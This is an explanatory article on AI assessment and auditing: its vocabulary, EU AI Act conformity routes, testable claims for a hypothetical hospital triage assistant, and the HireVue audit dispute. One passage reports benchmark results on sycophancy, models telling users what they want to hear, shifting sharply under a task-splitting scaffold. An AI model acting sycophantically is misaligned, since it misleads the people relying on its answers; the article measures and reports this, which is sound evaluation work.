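# Assessing AI systems for regulatory compliance and sector use: what audits can and cannot establish about reliability

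## What an AI assessment is

An AI assessment is a structured evaluation of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated criteria. It ends in a judgement about whether the system meets a law's requirements or is good enough for a given job. Companies assess their own products, and buyers assess products before buying them. Some laws require assessments, including the European Union's AI Act for systems it classes as high-risk and New York City's Local Law 144 for software that helps employers decide whom to hire. The definition given here is close to the one in *AI assessments*, a 2025 policy paper that the accounting firm EY produced with the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) and the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC).

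Most of the practice of AI assessment came from older fields. Accountants have long checked companies' financial statements for people who can't inspect the books themselves, and the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word "assurance" to accountancy, from which cyber security and quality management later took it. Product safety contributed testing laboratories, certificates and a formal vocabulary developed for manufactured goods. Software engineering contributed quality standards, and EY points to a 2024 European standard on the quality of AI systems that adapts an earlier one for ordinary software. AI assessment is less mature than these fields. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) observes that AI auditors mostly lack the standardised tools and metrics available to auditors of finance, healthcare or software.

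A hypothetical hospital is considering buying a triage assistant, software that reads an arriving patient's description of their symptoms and suggests how soon a clinician should see them. The company selling it built it on a large language model trained by another firm. That model is a general-purpose model, meaning it can be used for many tasks.

### The parts of an assessment

Every assessment has a subject, criteria, evidence, an assessor and a conclusion. Accountants use nearly the same list. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), adds that an assurance engagement involves three parties: the practitioner who checks (here, an outside assessor), the party responsible for what is checked (the company), and the users who will rely on the report (the hospital).

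The subject of an assessment is whatever the assessor examines. In the hospital's case, that could be the language model, the assistant, the assistant together with the nurses who read its suggestions, or the company's way of working. A finding about one of these doesn't carry over to the others. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives the example of a model that one customer uses to screen job applicants and another uses to draft emails. The screening may be the only use that warrants an independent check, and the finding would apply to that use, not to the developer or the model family. However, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which 57 percent of the measures proposed for responsible AI target the model and 3 percent target the full system, which is what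 the hospital is buying.

Criteria are the requirements or thresholds against which the assessor judges the subject. ICAEW asks that they be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Completeness is easy to overlook. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, describes a coffee pot that is tested for electrical safety against a standard covering only the cord, so it passes without anyone checking the heating element. Vague criteria are just as harmful. An assessor cannot check "the assistant is safe", but can check "the assistant rates no more than one in 100 life-threatening cases as non-urgent", provided someone has settled which cases count as life-threatening.

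Evidence can be test results, design documents, system logs or interviews with staff. Most readers want a conclusion, but EY notes that while some assessments include an explicit opinion or conclusion, others only summarise the procedures the assessor carried out. Such a summary leaves the assessment incomplete, and readers who need a verdict have to judge the evidence themselves. Even a clear verdict has a level of assurance, which is how much confidence the evidence can justify. The public tends to assume more assurance than that, which auditors call the expectations gap. For example, people take a clean audit of a company's accounts to mean that there is no fraud, when the auditor's mandate was narrower.

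### Audit, evaluation, verification, certification

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, clearly distinguish evaluation, which is measuring or analysing the properties of a system or the organisation behind it, from verification, which is confirming whether a specific claim is true. An assessor who runs 1,000 past cases through the triage assistant and counts the missed emergencies is evaluating. If the company's brochure claims that emergency physicians labelled those cases, an assessor who checks the labelling records is verifying. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) makes the same distinction and classes audit, certification and conformity assessment as verification. Audits as described in *Frontier AI Auditing* involve both activities, which seems closer to what an auditor of the triage assistant would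 have to do.

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), the international standard that defines the vocabulary of product testing, separates verification from validation. Verification confirms the truth of claims about things that have already happened, such as "the assistant was right in 96 percent of cases in last spring's trial". Validation confirms the plausibility of claims about an intended use, such as "the assistant will suit this emergency department". Plausibility is a weaker requirement than truth, but a fair one for a claim about the future.

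An audit is an assessment in which someone independent of the people who built or run the system examines evidence and reports a finding. Not every definition requires independence, but without it "audit" means almost the same as "assessment". The standards bodies' definition that Carnahan and Phelps quoted in 2018 called an audit a "systematic, independent, documented process". The 2020 edition drops "independent" and calls for an objective evaluation, with the requirements fixed before the audit begins.

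Certification is a later step in the sequence Carnahan and Phelps describe. Testing, inspection or an audit produces evidence, someone decides on that evidence whether the subject meets the requirements, and only then does someone issue a statement that it does. The statement is called a declaration if the supplier issues it and a certification if an independent body does. Accreditation is a similar statement that a certifier or laboratory is competent. A test report from a respected laboratory is therefore not a certificate. ISO/IEC also notes that a certificate is not a legal guarantee.

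All of these activities are forms of conformity assessment, which means showing whether a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. The EU AI Act uses the term more narrowly, for a set procedure that a high-risk system must go through before its provider may sell it.

Few writers on AI keep to these distinctions. EY found "assurance", "audit", "benchmark testing", "certification" and "verification" used for the same thing, and "audit" applied even to investigative journalism. Verma and colleagues, for example, describe as an audit the news organisation ProPublica's reporting on racial bias in COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) restricts "audit" to examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" for technology and process together, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. Davis and colleagues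 reviewed 58 publications on audits that look beyond the model to the wider system, and found that nearly two-thirds proposed or conceptualised an approach rather than applying an existing one. They also contrast AI with aerospace, where an audit requires an external auditor, a traceable process under a set standard, and tests at the same level as the fault in question, so a fault of the whole aircraft requires a test of the whole aircraft. Many so-called AI audits lack the required independence. A hospital that receives an "audit report" can learn much more from checking its subject, its criteria and who did the work than from its title.

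### Governance, conformity and performance

EY sorts AI assessments into three types according to what they are for.

| Type | The question it answers | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Does the organisation have suitable policies, processes and people to manage the system? | Who at the company reviews reports of missed emergencies, and can that person withdraw the product? |
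| Conformity | Does the system meet the laws, regulations or standards that apply to it? | Do the technical file and the instructions for use contain what the law requires? |
| Performance | How well does the system do its core job, on measures chosen beforehand? | How often does the assistant rate a heart attack as non-urgent? |

The types overlap, as EY says. An assessor who checks a company's procedures against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is assessing both governance and conformity. The standard covers how an organisation runs its AI work and contains no technical specification for individual products, so a certificate under it does not establish that a product complies with the AI Act. Conformity with the standard is often mistaken for compliance with the Act, but *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explicitly distinguishes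 the two. The triage company could properly earn the certificate and still sell an assistant that misses heart attacks. Conversely, the hospital cannot learn from good performance figures whether the company would notice if the assistant got worse next month.

A buyer usually needs more than one type of assessment. In *AI System Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) said that audits should at least be able to validate a company's claims about performance and limitations, as well as its governance controls. It also reported a worry among the people it consulted that audits would decline into checklists or "audit-washing", where a company uses an audit with weak criteria to make a system look better than it is.

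An independent report published by the UK government lists, as purposes of assessment, checking that a system works, checking that it follows the rules, and assessing open-ended risks for which existing rules are not enough. The last purpose fits the scheme badly. For example, a patient may trust the assistant's "non-urgent" label so much that she goes home. If no law or metric covers this risk, an assessor has no criterion to apply until somebody writes one.

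### First, second and third parties

Assessors also differ in their relation to the product. In a first-party assessment, the supplier assesses its own product, as when the triage company tests its assistant. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the product, as when the hospital tries the assistant on its old records before buying. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the product.

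Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a consultant whom the supplier hires and controls is doing first-party work, so an external assessor is not necessarily a third party. A regulator that enforces product law to protect consumers counts as a second party because it represents the users. The hospital's own trial counts as an assessment but not an audit, since the hospital is going to run the system.

First-party assessment is useful because the supplier knows the product best and can fix what it finds. Carnahan and Phelps consider a supplier's declaration generally suitable when a failure to conform would do little harm, or when penalties and recalls can deal with it afterwards. But outsiders have less reason to believe the result. Verma and colleagues report that the public does not regard internal audits as credible, in part because companies rarely publish them. Brundage and colleagues note that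 third parties may be free of conflicts of interest and yet lack the access they would need to judge the risk.

### Compliance, reliability and sector fitness

An assessment might establish an AI system's compliance, reliability or sector fitness, which are easy to confuse. Compliance is meeting the requirements of a law, rule or standard as written. Reliability is the probability that the system does its task correctly, over repeated use, under stated conditions. Sector fitness is being good enough for a particular job, with particular users and stakes, in a field such as medicine or hiring. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two, though they often occur together because a law can require accuracy and most medical jobs need a good deal of it.

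Suppose the only rules that apply to the hospital require it to tell patients that software is sorting them and to log every suggestion. The hospital does both, so its use of the assistant is compliant. But the assistant gives different answers to the same description on different days and often rates heart attacks as non-urgent, so it should not be used in an emergency department.

Now suppose a better assistant correctly rates 998 of every 1,000 patients in repeated tests when the patients are adults who type their symptoms in English. The company never wrote the technical documentation the law requires, and the buyer is a children's hospital. The assistant is reliable under its stated conditions, but it is non-compliant, and it is unfit for the hospital because the patients there fall outside those conditions.

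An AI tool can be unreliable and still fit for its job if the job, unlike triage, tolerates a low hit rate. Imagine a tool that suggests rare diagnoses a doctor may have overlooked. Nine in ten suggestions are wrong, but the doctor dismisses each of those in a few seconds, and the tenth occasionally changes a patient's treatment. Doctors could sensibly call that good enough. If the company also skipped a legally required registration, the tool is fit for its job but neither reliable nor compliant, and the hospital may still have to avoid using it.

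### What evaluation science supplies, and what an audit adds

Evaluation science is the study of how to measure AI systems so that the results are valid, repeatable and useful for decisions. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the interpretation someone puts on a test score. Evaluation science is still more an ambition than an established discipline. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, argue that it needs what any science needs, which is theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments whose results are consistent and generalise beyond the test, and steady refinement of both. Their model is something like the history of the thermometer, where disagreement between instruments led to better instruments and then to a better understanding of temperature. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue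 that the closest model is social science, which has long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly. Chouldechova, Atalla and Barocas (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, borrow a procedure from political science in which the researcher turns a loose concept into a precise one, writes rules for recognising it, and then applies the rules to cases. For the triage assistant, "misses emergencies" might become "rates a patient as less urgent than a panel of emergency physicians would", with written instructions for the panel and a set of real cases. Chouldechova and colleagues want the same care taken over the context of use and the metric.

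The test produces a number, say six missed emergencies in 400, but no standard for whether six is too many. In an audit, an independent auditor checks that the company ran the test as described and left nothing out, then judges whether the result meets the criterion set by the hospital or the law. If the measurement is poor, the judgement will be too, however independent the auditor is. Weidinger and colleagues cite a survey finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system. A test of the hospital's assistant alone, for example, leaves out the nurse who reads each suggestion and decides whether to follow it.

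## Defining the system, its purpose and the claim

The assessor has to decide whether the nurse belongs in the test before testing anything. An assessment starts with a written description of the subject, its purpose and the claim someone makes about it. EY lists poorly defined subjects among the main weaknesses of current AI assessments, and the rules it compares differ in what kind of thing an assessor examines. Under the EU AI Act, an assessor looks at the provider's technical documentation and quality management procedures, while under New York City's Local Law 144, an assessor looks at a hiring tool's outcomes. The G7's code of conduct for AI developers doesn't specify a subject.

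### Choosing the subject

The triage company decides what its product is for. The EU AI Act calls this the intended purpose, meaning the use, users and conditions the provider specifies. The company might write that the assistant suggests how soon a clinician should see an adult who walks into an emergency department and types their symptoms in English, and that a nurse reads every suggestion. Each phrase limits what the assessor has to test and where a hospital can rely on the result.

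To turn the language model into the assistant, the company added standing instructions that the model receives with each patient's message, a search step that fetches passages from medical guidelines, a link to the hospital's records, and a screen for the patient to type into. A model that can't recognise a heart attack from a plain description will probably make a poor assistant, so a bad score for the model is a useful warning. A good score is weaker evidence about the assistant, because any of the added parts can make the answer worse.

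The people who use a product can also make up for its faults or make them worse. Davis and colleagues give the example of the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and the pilots had no training in countering its errors. Better software tests might have exposed the problem with the update, but not the gap in the pilots' training. Evidence about the company's procedures is the best guide to whether anyone will notice that the assistant is missing emergencies, but the weakest guide to how many it misses.

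The assistant affects patients through the nurses who use it, so the hospital cares most about how the assistant and nurses perform together. This is also the most expensive thing to test, because it requires real staff on real shifts. An assessor can reasonably start by testing the assistant alone, as long as the claim covers only the assistant.

### Why a model's score does not carry over to the product

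In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how a model's safety scores change when a developer adds a scaffold, which is software that manages how the model works through a task. He tested six leading models from February 2026 on four safety benchmarks, first without a scaffold and then with three kinds of scaffold. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. Part of that drop occurred because the benchmark questions were mostly multiple-choice and the splitting usually removed the answer options, so the copies were answering a different kind of question from the one in the benchmark.

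The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in results, against 15.1 percent for the choice of benchmark. But a hospital buys one model in one scaffold, and individual models' scores changed much more than the average. On questions that test sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the third scaffold lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. A company building on either model could not have seen this in an average over six models. Gringras concludes that developers have to test each configuration separately, which seems right even though his benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness and similar traits, and not medicine.

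The evidence on retrieval comes from medicine, where developers add a search step so that a model can draw on current guidelines. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts checked answers to 200 medical questions, with and without retrieval. With retrieval, the share of answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o that the experts scored as factual fell from 68 to 62 percent. Only 21.8 percent of the passages the search fetched were relevant, and for 31 percent of the questions none were. When Kim and colleagues improved the search and filtered out irrelevant passages, all nine models they tried did better on medical exam questions than with ordinary retrieval, but the two strongest still did no better than with no retrieval. Adding guidelines to an assistant may therefore make it better or worse, and a company can't tell which from the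 model's own score.

Even the format of the answer can affect the measured result. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health product on 60 written cases, in 16 variants each, and reported that it rated 52 percent of emergencies as less urgent than they were. That figure rests on four of the 60 cases, the only ones whose answer key was unambiguously "emergency department now". *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reran the 60 cases, without the variants, on six general-purpose models but not on ChatGPT Health itself.

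The models under-triaged those four emergencies 17 percent of the time in the original exam-style format, which required a single-letter answer and ruled out clarifying questions. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues rewrote the cases as a patient might describe them and let the models answer in prose, the rate was 50 percent. With the same rewritten cases and a single-letter answer, it was 21 percent. A company cannot assume that prose answers will always score worse, because in a separate experiment on one asthma case, three models chose the right letter in 0 to 24 percent of attempts but gave the right advice every time when they could write freely.

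### How rarely audits reach the whole system

Davis and colleagues looked for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system fit together. They published their scoping review, a survey of what a field has published on a topic, in August 2026. They searched six databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a starting total of 4,259. To be included, a document had to deal with an audit of an AI system and examine connections beyond the model. Two reviewers voted on each document, and 58 were included.

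Of these 58 documents, 38 were only proposals. Most also lacked an external, independent auditor. Davis and colleagues give no exact count, but they report that over half of the documents never specify the auditor and nearly 75 percent take an internal approach. Fewer than 5 percent refer to an established standard or certification. Some still fail to distinguish the model from the system. One measured how well a model classified melanoma, a skin cancer, and presented the result as an audit of the system.

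These figures describe published research more than auditing practice. An audit that exists only as a proposal has no auditor whose independence can be assessed, and academic databases contain few of the audits that companies pay for. Still, anyone looking for a tested method of auditing a whole AI product would have found little they could use.

Davis and colleagues distinguish three kinds of connection: among the parts of one system, between a system and its surroundings, and between one AI system and another, as when a general-purpose model feeds a specialised product. The biggest gap in audits was in the third kind, where the two systems came from different companies. Audits mostly examined either the supplier's model or the finished product, and the two companies rarely worked together to trace a fault from one to the other.

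### What the product's builder can obtain from the model's supplier

The supplier that trained the assistant's language model holds much of the information an assessor might want about it. Article 53 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give builders enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties, though trade secrets remain protected. The minimum list, in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, includes the model's intended tasks, its architecture and size, its licence, the format of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include test results, which the supplier keeps in a fuller file available to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request.

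The EU's voluntary code of practice for these suppliers includes a *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or builders. Builders get the intended uses and a general account of how the supplier cleaned its data. Only the authorities get an account of how the supplier designed the training and what it did to detect bias in the data. The form has no field for test results. The law firm Kennedys says in *Transparency, copyright, security* that a supplier that follows the code must answer a builder's request for information within 14 days. Suppliers of open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, though a builder can inspect an open model directly.

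A builder could argue that the supplier must provide test results anyway, because nobody can understand a model's limitations without them. The argument has some force, but a company with a product to launch can't count on winning it. Many suppliers publish scores voluntarily, but as Gringras points out, those scores usually come from bare models, so the triage company has to produce the evidence about its own assistant. The company may also be unable to find out whether the model's training data contained the published triage cases it planned to use as a test.

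### The form of a testable claim

A sales pitch such as "safe and accurate for emergency triage" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the task, the population, the conditions, what counts as a failure, the tolerable failure rate, and the confidence required. The company agrees to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the assistant misses at most 2 percent of true emergencies among adults at the hospitals using it.

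| Part of the claim | What the parties agree | A looser version, easier to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Suggest how soon a clinician should see an arriving patient | Answer written medical questions |
| Population | Adults who arrive at the hospitals using the assistant | Invented patients in published test cases |
| Conditions | The assistant as installed, working from patients' own words, before a nurse changes anything | The bare model, working from tidy case summaries |
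| Failure that counts | A patient who needs emergency care now, in the view of a panel of emergency physicians, gets any lower rating | Such a patient gets the lowest rating |
| Tolerated rate | 2 percent of true emergencies | 2 percent of all patients |
| Confidence | The results rule out a true rate above 2 percent, at 95 percent confidence | The rate seen in the test is 2 percent or less |

Looser versions of the claim can look like minor edits but change what it means. For example, the tolerated rate of missed emergencies could be a share of all patients or only of those with emergencies. If 1,000 adults arrive, 50 of them with true emergencies, and the assistant misses 10 of those, a brochure could truthfully say that it missed 1 percent of patients, although it missed 20 percent of emergencies.

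The definition of failure can matter just as much. In the test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, every prose answer that counted as under-triage of an emergency had told the patient to see a doctor the same day. The scale had only "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", so a same-day recommendation went into the lower category. The under-triage rate is 50 percent if that recommendation counts as a miss and zero if it doesn't. Clinicians have to decide which is right for a severe asthma attack before anyone sees the results.

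The claim includes a confidence level because a test covers only some patients. At 95 percent confidence, an assistant whose true miss rate is above 2 percent should pass no more than one time in 20. Six missed emergencies in 400 is a rate of 1.5 percent, which is below 2 percent. But an assistant with a true rate above 2 percent could easily do that well by chance, so the result would not establish the claim.

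Even the strict version would pass an assistant that rates every patient as an emergency, because it misses none. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, found a milder form of this tendency in a tool made for physicians. Overrating urgency is a better error than underrating it, but in a crowded department a false alarm can delay another patient's care. The hospital therefore needs a second claim, with its own tolerated rate, about patients whose urgency the assistant overrates.

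### Who sets the tolerated rate

The company has an interest in a generous limit on missed emergencies, and the assessor has no particular authority to decide how many a community should accept. An assessor who picks the limit after seeing the results can also make any product pass. In the audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed, developers or experts in the field typically set the thresholds. Experts can describe the consequences of a missed heart attack, but deciding how many to accept is partly a value judgment. Where a law sets the limit, that is the minimum requirement. Otherwise, the best people to set it are probably the hospitals' clinical leaders, who are responsible for the patients, ideally after consulting some of them.

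Whoever decides needs a baseline to compare the number with, and the most natural one is current practice. Suppose old records show that triage nurses at these hospitals miss about 3 percent of emergencies. With a limit of 2 percent, the hospitals will accept the assistant only if it does better than the nurses. This is fair to the product, since the alternative to buying it is current practice, not perfection. But current practice may be bad. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* cites a 2017 analysis of 28 studies that found no change over 25 years in hiring discrimination against African Americans. A hiring tool that only matched the human record would continue that discrimination.

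Human experts are a more demanding baseline, but a less reliable one than they appear. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician what would be appropriate in 15 of their most disputed cases, the physician's answer fell within the range accepted by the answer key in only six. These cases were chosen largely because of disagreement, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary ones. But a limit of 2 percent is meaningless if the experts who define a "true emergency" disagree about far more than 2 percent of patients, so the claim relies on a panel rather than one doctor. Patients who arrive at night are not seen by a panel with time to deliberate, so a product could do worse than the panel and still do better than the staff on duty.

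A legal minimum has the advantage of holding everyone to the same standard. Under the four-fifths rule used by US hiring regulators, a selection process raises a warning if any group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If 75 percent of men and 70 percent of women pass, the ratio is 0.93 and the process is within the rule. The rule is easy to check, but it covers only one kind of harm. A tool that picked applicants at random would satisfy it, apart from chance variation, and would be useless to an employer. For the hospitals, it seems sensible to treat any legal limit as a floor, measure current practice on the same kinds of patients, and require an improvement on that practice.

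### HireVue and the claim that grew

HireVue, whose software large employers use to screen job applicants, drew criticism over a claim in 2021. It had hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) to audit one use of its software: ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The software scored applicants' recorded interview answers and their performance in psychometric games on qualities such as adaptability. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

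ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) concluded that the HireVue assessments it examined "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also said that the audit was not comprehensive, that it left out the custom assessments HireVue builds around a client's own measures of job performance, and that the audited case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. In its press release the following month, HireVue (2021) quoted the favourable conclusion and called the audited product "a representative use case".

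Several publications accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit. HireVue replied, in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), that the press release had specified the scenario, that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use, and that the one they chose overlapped substantially with what most candidates go through. This is partly fair, since the release did identify the early-career assessment. But calling that assessment representative invited readers to extend the finding to the other products, which the auditor had expressly declined to do. HireVue also said it had made the report public, but according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, readers had to sign a legal agreement to open it, and many people would have seen only the press release.

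The evidence was also narrow. According to Brookings, a US think tank, ORCAA relied on HireVue's documents and on interviews, and did not analyse the company's data or test its models. HireVue told The Markup that it had not restricted access. Brookings contrasts this with an audit of Pymetrics, another hiring company, in which university researchers examined data and source code for seven models, some of them picked at random. Random selection stops a company from submitting only its best product. ORCAA had urged HireVue to choose a challenging case, and a pass on a hard case would be some evidence that easier ones would pass too. Brookings thought the audit had missed the types of model most likely to be biased, but outsiders can't tell whether it was right without tests of the custom assessments.

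The phrase "work as advertised" also does not define what would count as failure. ORCAA checked whether the software's scores matched those that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, while meeting fair-hiring standards. It did not establish that people with high scores do the job well, though an employer might reasonably take the phrase to mean that they do.

The audit found that HireVue's software set aside about 5 percent of videos for a person to score because they contained too little to analyse, and that the rate differed between ethnic groups. HireVue traced much of the difference to very short answers, which minority candidates gave more often. A triage assistant might likewise decline to rate patients who type only a few words, some of whom will be too ill to type more. If the assessor leaves those patients out of the count, the miss rate falls without making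 anyone safer. The triage claim should therefore cover every adult who was meant to use the assistant, with an emergency that it fails to rate counted as a miss.

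## Checking a broad legal duty: conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The triage company and its hospitals chose the 2 percent limit on missed emergencies themselves. The EU AI Act would not have given them a figure, because it requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, decides what level is appropriate and must show through a conformity assessment that the system reaches it. The assessment covers both the system and the company's management. For most kinds of high-risk system, the provider carries out the whole assessment itself.

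### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including biometrics, education, hiring, policing and access to essential services. One entry covers "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", which describes the hospital's assistant almost exactly. An AI system is also high-risk if it is either a product or a safety component of one, such as a lift or a toy, and the EU law for that kind of product requires an outside check.

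A provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk. Article 6, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment, as long as the provider documents its reasoning before selling them. The triage company might say that its system's suggestion only prepares the nurse's decision. That argument is weak, because the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and EU data protection law counts automated evaluation of a person's health as profiling.

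The rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, largely because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

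A system that is already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, if the triage company lawfully sells even one copy before the deadline, it can go on selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment. Exempt systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. So in 2028 a company could legally offer a hospital an assistant that has never had a conformity assessment, and a buyer should ask whether it has had one.

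### What the provider has to show

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning the company's documented procedures for designing, testing, releasing and monitoring its products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording.

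| Article | What it requires | What an assessor might look for in the triage company's file |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life | A list of ways the assistant could harm patients, what the company did about each, and why the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 10 | Relevant and sufficiently representative data | Where the test patients came from and how they compare with patients at the hospitals |
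| 11 | Technical documentation, finished before sale | A file from which an outsider could check the other requirements |
| 12 | Automatic logs | A record of each suggestion, good enough to trace a missed emergency |
| 13 | Instructions for use | The assistant's purpose, accuracy and known limitations |
| 14 | Human oversight | Evidence that a nurse can understand a suggestion, override it and resist relying on it too much |
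| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Test results, including for unusual inputs and deliberate attacks |
| 17 | Quality management | Written procedures, the people responsible for them, and proof that staff follow them |

An assessor can settle some of these points just by looking, such as whether the assistant logs its suggestions. Other requirements depend on judgement, such as whether the data are "sufficiently" representative or the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider makes that judgement first, so the assessor needs to see the provider's reasons as well as its conclusion.

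Article 10 is hard to apply to a product built on another firm's model. The triage company can describe the patients in its own test, but it can't examine the text used to train the language model, and Article 53 doesn't require the supplier to tell it much. Article 25 is more useful because it requires the supplier of a model used in a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the provider, covering the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. A company can therefore ask for the supplier's test results in that agreement, though it may struggle to get them from a supplier many times its size.

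Small companies may submit technical documentation on a simplified form, and those without linked or partner businesses may also meet parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way. They must still meet the same substantive requirements in Articles 9 to 15 as everyone else.

### Accuracy without a number

Article 15 sets no accuracy figure, and it would be hard to write one because the article covers software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or sorts emergency patients. An error rate that is tolerable in one of these uses could be disastrous in another. However, this flexibility lets the company with the most to gain from a low standard propose the standard.

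The Act restricts how the provider can choose. Article 8 requires it to take account of the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the provider must set both the measure and the limit before it tests. An assessor can check this from the dates on the documents. If the 2 percent limit first appears in a file written after the results came in, the provider has not met the requirement, even if 2 percent is a sensible limit.

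Suppose a rival company sells a triage assistant with a limit of 8 percent. It set the limit in advance, passed its own test and printed the figure in the instructions. Article 15 does not automatically make that unlawful. An assessor who objects has to argue that 8 percent is inappropriate for emergency triage. The argument would be strong, because in the invented example the hospitals' nurses miss only about 3 percent, a competing product does better than that, and the rival's own risk file presumably lists death as a possible result of a missed heart attack. But if the rival assesses itself, nobody may make that argument before the product goes on sale.

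The buyer's main protection is disclosure. Articles 13 and 15 require the instructions for use to state the accuracy that the provider has tested and users can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could change it. A hospital can compare this declaration with its own needs and hold the provider to it later. The hospital should read the metric closely, because an accuracy figure for all patients can hide a high rate of missed emergencies.

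### Which systems need an outside assessor

The Act does not require an outside audit of every high-risk system. Article 43 sets out two routes for conformity assessment, and Annexes VI and VII give the details. AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), an unofficial copy of the original Act, includes both annexes, which the Digital Omnibus did not amend.

Under the Annex VI route, known as internal control, the provider carries out the assessment itself, with no outsider involved. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, uses its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. National authorities can demand the documentation later, but nobody has to approve it before the system goes on sale.

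The route in Annex VII involves a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. The notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can examine training and test data where this is relevant, ask for more evidence, and run its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can request access to the trained model if every other reasonable means of checking has failed. If satisfied, it issues a certificate and then audits the provider periodically.

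| Kind of high-risk system | Route | Is an outside assessor compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| A use in areas 2 to 8 of Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or emergency triage | Internal control | No |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards | Provider chooses either route | No |
| Biometrics, where those standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | Notified body | Yes |
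| A product under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift | The procedure in that product's own law, with the AI requirements added | Depends on that law |
| A product under those laws that also has a use in Annex III | Same as for the product | Depends on that law |

Within Annex III, only biometric systems can require a notified body. These are systems that identify people remotely, categorise them by their bodily features, or infer their emotions. Their providers have the choice shown in SpringLex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024) only if they have applied harmonised European standards, so they do not have it if the standards for Articles 9 to 15 do not exist yet. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority replaces the notified body, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*.

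The Commission can extend the outside check to the other seven areas. When it decides, it has to consider how well internal control is preventing harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, according to the text of the article published by the law firm activeMind.legal. Capacity matters because requiring an outside assessor for every hiring tool and exam grader would achieve little if there were too few competent assessors. But a shortage of assessors is not evidence that companies assess themselves well, and a buyer of a self-assessed product should treat the result as the supplier's own claim.

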